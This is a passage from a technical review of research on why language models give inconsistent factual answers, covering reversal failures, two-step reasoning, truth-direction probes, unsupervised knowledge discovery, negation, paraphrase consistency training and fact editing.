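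That result alone is weak evidence, because a network's activations should differ anyway depending on whether it is about to output a person's name or a job description. The researchers therefore looked for a regular relationship between the two sets of activations. They subtracted the activations for the reversed fact from those for the original, and trained a probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. For Gemma, the probe could not distinguish a fact's reversal from an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same A.

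Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored two entries. They tested only for linear relationships, so a nonlinear link between the two directions remains possible. The probe results suggest that BERT organises facts around their subject more strongly than Gemma does, but the distances suggest the opposite.

Jeon and colleagues seem at first to have found a single entry. They studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting with blanks and filling them in, and which suffer less from the reversal curse. In a one-layer version with a suitable way of encoding position, a visible word B adds this amount to the score of A as the missing word:

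contribution of B to A = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A, regardless of where the two words appear. The attention weight α depends on their positions and determines how much of that support reaches the blank. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model uses the same value to answer "B is ___". Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences in which A always came before B. The masked diffusion model recovered A in 34% to 56% of reversed sequences, depending on their length, whereas a next-word model recovered it in none. In LLaDA, a full-sized masked diffusion model, the probability of the right answer to reversed questions also rose during one-directional training, but it stayed lower than for questions in the original order.

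The two papers are compatible because Y(A, B) applies in both word orders, but only when the model is asked for A. Asking for B, as in "A is ___", depends on Y(B, A), which training raises separately when it hides B. So even in this account a fact has two entries, one for each item the model may have to supply, and masking fills in both from a single sentence. This would also explain why accuracy fell to zero when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A. If the entries are separate, later training could change one but not the other, and two answers that were previously correct would then contradict each other.

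### Two-step questions

A model can also know two facts and fail to combine them. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity, because he connects the two facts and the question doesn't mention him. Press and colleagues (2023) named the failure to combine known facts the compositionality gap, which one can express as a share:

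compositionality gap = combined questions answered wrongly ÷ combined questions whose two parts the model answers correctly

Models do much better if they can write out their reasoning. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the bridge entity is in the prompt, and the model only has to recall one more fact. To test whether a model can combine facts internally, researchers make it answer immediately.

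*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of combined questions, using 20 pairs of well-known facts and three small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Together, the models answered 119 of the 120 single-fact questions correctly, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right. With a different wording, one model's score rose from 12 to 14 and another's fell from 12 to 11.

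When the models were wrong, they typically answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This appears to be a contradiction, because the same model can name both Hamlet's country and its capital. But the model may have stopped after the first step, in which case the answer is weak evidence that it has the capital wrong.

Correct answers are also hard to interpret. Many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could associate them without using Lennon as the intermediate step. To prevent this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

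### Facts learned separately

A model can't have already seen the answer to a question about invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 chains in which one person is married to another, who was born in a certain city. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included combined questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

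The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. The researchers could also check the probabilities in the two open models, where the right city was about as likely as a city taken from another question. The models showed no preference for a rival city, which points to a missing inference, as with the reversed celebrities.

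One possible cause is the order of the network's layers. A model processes a prompt from the lowest layer to the highest, so it can't use the bridge entity to look up the second fact if that fact is stored in a layer it has already passed. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy should be about 50%. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. Training the network to represent the bridge entity internally didn't help either.

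The models were better at combining invented facts that appeared together, either in one training document or in the prompt. They were also better at combining an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, examined what kind of training makes this possible. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the training text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend, while for a held-out group it contained only single facts. They tried nine ways of writing the extra text, four of which appear below. Scores are in percent,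 and a triple is a fact in database form.

| Extra training text | Single facts, held-out people | Two-step questions, exposed people | Two-step questions, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 97 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined facts in sentences, friend named | 89 | 2 | 2 |
| Combined facts in sentences, friend not named | 75 | 54 | 1 |
| Sentences and triples, both with and without the friend's name | 82 | 76 | 1 |

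The models could answer new two-step questions about exposed people if some of the training text had left out the bridge entity, as the questions do. None of the nine methods helped with the held-out people. Some of the extra text made the models worse at recalling single facts about them, but that doesn't explain the failure, since a Llama-style network that still recalled 99% of those facts also scored 1% on the two-step questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. Their largest model had 774 million parameters.

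### Why the second step fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure to the second fact. They trained an eight-layer network on artificial facts and included only some of them in two-step training questions. The network later learned to answer new two-step questions when the first fact had never appeared in such a question, but its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had never appeared in one.

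The lower layers identified the bridge entity by layer five. When the researchers replaced the entity's representation with one taken from a different fact about the same entity, the network still gave the right answer late in training, so the representation was largely independent of the context it came from.

The difficulty lay in the upper layers. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers just turn it into an output word. In a two-step question, the bridge entity becomes available only halfway up, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. Training had never required them to do this for facts that appeared only on their own.

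This could also explain the Python example. Pretraining text probably mentions the creator of Python in many indirect ways, so the second step was familiar and only the fact about Kevin was new. It may also explain why moving facts to higher layers didn't help Balesni and colleagues, if those layers had learned to look the facts up from a name in the text rather than from an internal representation of the bridge entity.

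Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem in their small network by running the same four layers twice, so that the second lookup used the weights that had learned the single facts. This approach worked less well in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), where an ordinary looped network trained on artificial data answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-step training examples. Two of their three improved designs, which pass the bridge entity to the second round as an input word, answered nearly all of these questions when trained to predict only the answer. When these designs were trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then fell, although the networks retained both facts.

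### Current models

Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always make a two-step question easy. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gives three people's birth years, matches each of three other people to one of them born in the same year, and asks for the birth year of one of these other three. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Balesni and colleagues' models did better with facts in the prompt, perhaps because they had been trained on instructions and two-step questions.

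There is less evidence about the largest models. Balesni and colleagues tested several frontier models on questions about real people and places. All of them did worse without written reasoning, though the gap seemed smaller in larger models. The researchers could not rule out that the larger models had memorised more of the answers. The 2026 experiments on immediate answers used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest models behave.

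Models still make errors when they write out their reasoning. In *Omanic* (2026), which used longer chains of facts, GPT-5.2 scored at most 66% on any measure and Claude Opus 4.5 at most 77% when they reasoned step by step. Those scores don't measure the compositionality gap, because a model may have lacked one of the facts. Some of the apparent errors also came from the scoring. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning, it did much better on multiple-choice questions but worse on open ones, because the scoring program often couldn't find its final answer in long passages of prose.

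## Whether the model's internal states are more consistent than its answers

A model might represent facts consistently and still give contradictory answers, because the contradictions could arise when it turns that representation into words. Laubrock's results for negation fit this description, since trained probes separated true from false almost perfectly in models that answered poorly. Researchers test how general this is by comparing a model's activations for different wordings of the same fact.

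### Clusters in BERT's activations

Elazar and colleagues examined whether the internal states of the models they tested on ParaRel were more consistent than the models' answers. They recorded the last layer's activations at the blank, from which the model computes its answer. They then grouped these activations into clusters, first using as many clusters as the relation had patterns (wordings), and then as many as it had subjects (such as countries). If a model mainly represented the fact, its activations for all the sentences about the capital of Wales should have ended up together. Instead, the clusters mostly grouped sentences with the same wording but different countries.

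This happened even for the capital-of relation, where BERT-large's answers rarely contradict each other. Across relations, cluster quality had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were, except in the whole-word version of BERT-large, where the correlation was about 0.4.

These results don't rule out a stable representation of the fact. The distance between two activations depends on all the numbers in them, while the answer may depend on only a few. In this invented example, each activation has just two numbers:

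| Input | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Wales is ___" | 0 | 1 |
| "Wales's capital, ___" | 10 | 1 |
| "The capital of France is ___" | 0 | −1 |
| "France's capital, ___" | 10 | −1 |

The two sentences about Wales are 10 apart, but "The capital of Wales is ___" and "The capital of France is ___" are only 2 apart, so a clustering program would group the sentences by wording. A read-out that used only the second number would still give "Cardiff" for both sentences about Wales and "Paris" for both about France. Elazar and colleagues similarly conclude that only part of the representation explains the model's answers, and that most of the distance between activations reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answers.

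### How researchers find a truth direction

Finding the relevant part requires a more targeted method than clustering. Most researchers look for a truth direction by fitting a trained probe to one layer's activations for labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They usually take the activations at the final token, because it can draw on everything before it. The probe has this form:

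p(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations minus their average over all the statements. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list w, adds up the results, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights w are the truth direction. A simpler way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

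A common score for these probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A score of 0 means the probe separates the statements perfectly but reverses the labels.

A probe might create the separation itself instead of finding it in the network. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements. With the original weights, all four scored 1.0, so the separation comes from the model's training.

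### Searching without labels

Labels record what researchers think is true, which may differ from what the model represents as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels, using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They called their method contrast-consistent search.

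The method starts with yes/no questions and writes out each one twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They then train a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training reduces this loss, averaged over the questions:

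loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make it zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises low confidence. With both probabilities at 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.01 + 0.04, and with 1 and 0, it is zero.

The loss doesn't determine which side of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the data. For the other five, the unsupervised probes were 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one option. Guessing would score 50%. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained more information than the unsupervised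 method found.

The probes' accuracy varied less between prompts than the answers' accuracy did, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. But accuracy can be the same on two prompts even when the verdicts on individual questions differ, as happened with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, where the errors cancelled out. The probes were also trained on all the prompts together.

The other result is more persuasive. The researchers put several questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, to encourage the models to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without the misleading examples and 83.8% with them, so the information it used was still in the model's activations.

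### Why consistency doesn't identify truth

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of a question can satisfy it perfectly. Suppose, for example, that a probe responds only to whether a question is about an animal:

| Question | Right answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
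|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe has the lowest possible loss but gets half the questions wrong. It is completely consistent, since it never labels both "Yes" and "No" as correct answers to the same question. A probe that tracks any other yes-or-no property of the questions can also reach zero loss. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

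The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, the probe was meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many training runs, the probe instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

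A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion better than the actual tone of the review. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared in both Alice's opinion and the proposed answer.

A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion of the text out of the prompt. The prompt described her only as someone who always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the training runs produced a probe that gave Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies and the right answers for everything else.

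Contrast-consistent search seems to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues found that it made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the method then finds the next most prominent one, which need not be truth.

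Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so Chinchilla's activations still contained information about what was true. This information was hard to identify by consistency alone. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency conditions would solve this problem, because a model that predicts what different people write probably also represents their beliefs, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

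### Truth directions and negation

Labels don't remove the ambiguity if the labelled statements are too alike. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier test of a kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell's training statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

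One possible reason is that a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish truth from a feature that reverses under negation:

| Statement | General truth feature | Feature that reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 |

The two features have the same values in the first two rows. The second feature amounts to whether Paris and the named country belong together, regardless of what the sentence states about them. This resembles the word association that Kassner and Schütze suspected was behind BERT's answers to negated questions.

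Bao and colleagues argued that the failure came from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

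They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, even one only slightly better than guessing. They also tested only one layer per model, and the choice of layer matters a great deal.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they classified almost every statement the wrong way round. By the middle layers, the probes also classified negated statements well.

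Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each feature accounted for. At layer 7, the feature that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% and the general feature for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general feature accounted for more. The network seems to represent whether the city and country match first, and to process "not" later.

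This may explain part of the earlier disagreement. Bao and colleagues tested the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, close to the point where the two features are equally strong, so mixed results are unsurprising. Llama-2-7B might also have passed at a later layer, so its failure is weak evidence that it lacks a consistent truth direction. The same problem could have affected the larger models that passed, but Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

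### Typos, word order and translation

A probe that fails on reworded statements may have learned the wrong direction, or the rewording may have disrupted the representation itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by training new probes on the altered statements. If true and false statements remain separable after an alteration, a new probe should be able to tell them apart, even if the direction has changed.

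They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets. One contained simple true and false statements. For the other three, which were question-and-answer benchmarks, they paired each question with a right or wrong answer. They altered the text in five ways:

- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters
- unusual word order, like that of the *Star Wars* character Yoda
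- machine translation into French or Spanish
- negation

They also needed a measure of how unusual each altered text was. Perplexity is a common choice:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. For an OLMo model, whose training data is public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases rarer in that data.

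The researchers compared linear and non-linear probes of the model's internal states with the model's own verdicts, which they got by asking it whether a statement was correct after showing it six worked examples. On the simple statements, all three methods scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before any alteration. Scores fell as perplexity rose, and they fell faster for the model's own verdicts (a slope of −0.64) than for the two kinds of probe (−0.43 to −0.46). For this model, the internal states were therefore somewhat steadier than the answers, but they were still considerably affected.

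The size of the effect depended on the model and the data. These are some of the slopes for the non-linear probe:

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations degrade in all the models. The results for Gemma 3 4B hardly support this, because the margin of error on each of its four slopes is at least as large as the slope itself.

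More surprisingly, the largest model had the steepest slopes, even though the models' own verdicts became slightly more robust with size. One possible explanation is the choice of layers. The researchers tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 and two near the end, then used whichever worked best on the unaltered text. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so this left out most of the middle of the network, including layer 33, which Bao and colleagues had picked as the best. Altered text may also take more layers to process than ordinary text, in which case the probes could have missed information that the model computed in other layers.

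Some of the alterations may also have removed the information needed to judge a statement. Five typos in a sentence as short as "Paris is in France" could make it impossible to tell which city or country it names. The effect of translation is harder to explain this way. Translation lowered the probes' scores sharply without raising perplexity, although errors by the translation program could account for some of the drop. Even on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the probes' scores fell at least as fast as on the whole set.

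Negation left the scores of both kinds of probe unchanged but lowered the scores of the model's own verdicts. Haller and colleagues infer that the representations are robust to negation and that Levinstein and Herrmann's failures came from the probes, whereas Bao and colleagues had blamed the models. But training a new probe on negated statements makes the task easier. If every statement contains "not", the probe can use the feature that reverses, with the labels swapped, and ignore the "not". A model that has to judge the statement itself cannot use this shortcut. The result therefore shows that the network contains the information needed to judge negated statements, but not that it combines that information into a verdict.

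An instruction can change the truth direction even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions found by the two kinds of probe were almost at right angles. In some layers, a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was present. This complicates comparisons between internal states and answers, because many studies train their probes on bare statements, while a model's answers come from prompts that include a question.

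### Four requirements for a belief

A direction that separates true from false statements may not resemble a belief. Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs at all, because they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still keep track of many truths because this is useful. A model might likewise represent what is true in order to predict text better.

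Whether a model does this is an empirical question. They propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: its verdicts are logically compatible, stay the same under rewording, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
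- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, when producing its output.

Accuracy is the best supported of the four, at least for simple facts, where several studies found that probes separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. When Poulis and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell if equations with three operations were correct, it scored only 0.59, even though it was trained on equations of that kind. High accuracy also doesn't establish that a probe detects truth, because test statements need undisputed answers, and the true statements among them are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that had learned one of these other properties would make mistakes on disputed questions, where nobody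 could check its answers.

Coherence among a model's internal states matters most when its answers contradict each other. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that without coherence, a model can't be interpreted as having roughly one view of the world. The evidence that models have it is mixed. In the middle layers of some recent models, a single direction separates true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on single statements, also did better than chance on pairs joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. But typos and translation weakened the separation between true and false statements in most of the models that Haller and colleagues tested.

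None of these experiments used ordinary paraphrases like ParaRel's, which Haller and colleagues considered too difficult to generate automatically. AUROC is also the wrong measure of consistency, because a probe could score 0.9 on each of two wordings and misclassify different statements in each. To measure how consistent the internal states are across paraphrases, researchers would have to compare the probe's outputs for the same fact under each pair of wordings.

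The evidence for uniformity has grown stronger since Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, but only for simple tasks. They cited a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which even affirmative and negated statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative statements at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also worked for negated statements and for pairs of facts. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the same factual tasks.

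On counting, however, a probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, scored 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's internal states contained the information, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

Use is the hardest requirement to test, because a researcher has to change the representation and see what happens to the output. Du and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of use, since copying internal states pushed a model's verdict from "false" towards "true". However, a belief should affect more than verdicts on statements. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone going out in the rain who asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a model used its representation of "umbrellas help keep people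 dry" as a belief, shifting that representation towards falsity should stop the model from recommending the umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein note that comprehensive tests of this kind don't yet exist.

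## Training and correcting models to be consistent

Researchers have tried to remove contradictions by penalising them during training, editing individual facts, and passing a model's answers to a separate program that resolves conflicts. Each approach works to some extent. The original model's response to these corrections might also show whether it already had a fact but failed to express it, or had no settled answer.

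### Penalising disagreement between paraphrases

Nothing in ordinary pretraining directly requires a model to give the same answer to two paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues added this requirement by training BERT-base further with an extra loss. For each subject, the loss compares the probabilities the model gives to the candidate answers under every pair of patterns. If Qₙ and Qₘ are the probability distributions for patterns n and m:

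consistency loss = Σ over pairs n < m of [KL(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over answers a of P(a) × log[P(a) ÷ Q(a)]

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Its value usually depends on which distribution comes first, so the loss adds the values for both orders. The researchers compared whole distributions rather than top answers because the top answer changes in jumps, which gives training no gradual signal.

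Suppose a model gives NBC 80% and ABC 20% after one wording, but 40% and 60% after another. The loss for this pair is about 0.72. It falls to zero if both wordings give NBC 80%, but also if both give ABC 80%, because the formula doesn't include the right answer. The researchers therefore combined it with BERT's usual loss for filling in masked words, using ParaRel's own sentences:

total loss = λ × consistency loss + masked-word loss

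The weight of the consistency loss is λ. They trained on three relations, such as a film's original language, chose the settings using three more, and tested on the other 25. The table gives average percentages for these 25.

| Further training | Right on LAMA's wording | Pairs that agree | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
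| Masked-word loss only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Constant answer, for comparison | 24.4 | 100.0 | 24.4 |

When trained with the consistency loss alone, BERT gave consistent answers much more often but got only 16.9% of the facts right, fewer than the constant-answer baseline. Masked-word training alone produced almost half of the 5.8-point gain in consistency, so BERT may have been inconsistent partly because it had little training on bare sentences like ParaRel's.

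The training contained no facts from the 25 test relations, so the newly correct answers probably relied on something BERT had already learned. This is some evidence that BERT had stored those facts but didn't retrieve them reliably. However, the model could also have scored higher on the strict measure by giving each relation's most common answer more often. When fine-tuned on another task, the SQuAD set of questions about short passages, the more consistent BERT did no better than the ordinary one, even on paraphrased questions.

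### Training recent models on paraphrases

Later researchers applied the same idea to instruction-trained models. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it, and check that the paraphrase leads to the same option. This resembles the self-paraphrasing that Faghih and colleagues tested, except that the model learns it through training.

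Each test question had three wordings, and Choi measured a model's accuracy on each over eight orderings of the options. The consistency score is based on how much these three accuracies vary:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of the three accuracies)

The table shows XParaCon converted back to the average standard deviation, in percentage points, so lower is better. The test questions come from the same benchmarks as the training questions but were not used for training.

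| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: deviation | Maths: accuracy | Maths: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama's consistency improved most, but Choi had chosen questions that the original Llama answered reliably under some wordings but not others. Almost any change to Llama would probably have reduced its deviation on these questions, so the smaller gains of Mistral and Qwen are better evidence of the training's effect. On maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Low deviation does not imply high accuracy, because a model that is wrong under every wording has no deviation. Before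 training, Mistral's maths accuracy varied much less across wordings than Llama's, although Mistral got less than half as many answers right.

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to reword questions so that another model would answer them wrongly. A paraphrase earned no reward if a judge model decided that the meaning had changed. The paraphrases also affected GPT-5, a much stronger model. Of the factual questions in PopQA that GPT-5 had answered correctly, it got 8% wrong after one paraphrase and 18% wrong after at least one of five. Some paraphrases may have changed the question in ways the judge missed, because the training rewarded only paraphrases that got past the judge.

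Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of questions from another set, SimpleQuestions. They tested it on up to eight new paraphrases per question, from several paraphrasing models. These are the percentages for paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3:

| Measure | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Single paraphrases answered correctly | 21.6 → 26.3 | 15.9 → 17.9 |
| Questions right on every paraphrase | 5.7 → 18.3 | 6.1 → 10.6 |
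| Questions right on at least one paraphrase | 42.0 → 36.0 | 26.5 → 24.5 |

PopQA is the stricter test because the fine-tuning used none of its questions. A perfectly consistent model would score the same in all three rows, and training brought the scores closer together. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became better at keeping to answers it could already give, rather than learning new facts.

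The fall in the last row complicates this, because after training Qwen missed every wording of some questions that it had previously answered correctly in at least one. Those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, or facts it had learned weakly and lost when training favoured a different answer. The study describes its fine-tuning experiment as preliminary and reports no comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary paraphrases.

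### Editing one fact

Consistency training changes how a model answers questions in general, while editing methods change a model's weights to correct its answer to one question. Hase and colleagues trained a second network that takes the question, the model's current answer and the desired answer, and outputs the changes to the weights.

Using this method to correct wrong answers raised paraphrase consistency on the edited facts from 61.4% to 94.5% on zsRE and from 24.7% to 84.6% on Wikidata5m. The edits carried over less reliably to implied statements. After an edit made the models accept a statement like "A viper is a vertebrate", they were right about the implied statement 75.5% of the time, up from 58.3% but below the 85.6% for implications of statements they had accepted without an edit.

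The edits also changed answers that should have stayed the same. A single edit on Wikidata5m preserved 63.5% of the answers to other questions, and only 47.9% when the other question was about the same person. For instance, correcting the award someone received could change the model's answer about where they had studied. After ten edits in a row, these figures fell to 27.8% and 7.4%.

Overall accuracy fell by only 1.7 points after one edit, because many of the answers that changed went from one wrong answer to another. On zsRE, about 96% of correct answers stayed the same after an edit, compared with 75% of wrong ones. This suggests that the models only weakly favored many of their wrong answers.

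Hase and colleagues mapped these side effects in what they call belief graphs. They reversed a model's verdict on one statement, drew an arrow from it to every other statement whose verdict changed, then restored the model and repeated this for the next statement. The graph for FEVER, a set of true and false claims, had 10,444 statements and about 1.9 million arrows, or roughly 180 per statement.

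The researchers found no reason why some statements had links and others didn't. The links also didn't reliably form chains. When editing A changed B and editing B changed C, editing A also changed C 67% of the time on FEVER and 24% of the time on Leap-of-Thought. The most damaging 5% of edits on Leap-of-Thought each turned at least 2,752 correct verdicts wrong, out of 8,642 statements.

Many facts share the same weights, so an edit can change an unrelated answer even if the model hasn't connected the two. An arrow in the graph therefore doesn't establish that the model inferred one fact from another. Which arrows appear depends on the editing method as well as on the model.

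### Whether implications follow an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test what else changes after an edit. One of their invented edits gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question then check whether:

- simple logical consequences hold, such as Prince being Carminowe's sibling
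- the model can combine the new fact with one about Carminowe, such as his profession
- the model can reach the new fact through another one, as when someone asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records
- the edit also applies to Prince's full name, Prince Rogers Nelson
- Prince keeps his real sister, Tyka Nelson
- unrelated facts, such as who his mother is, stay the same

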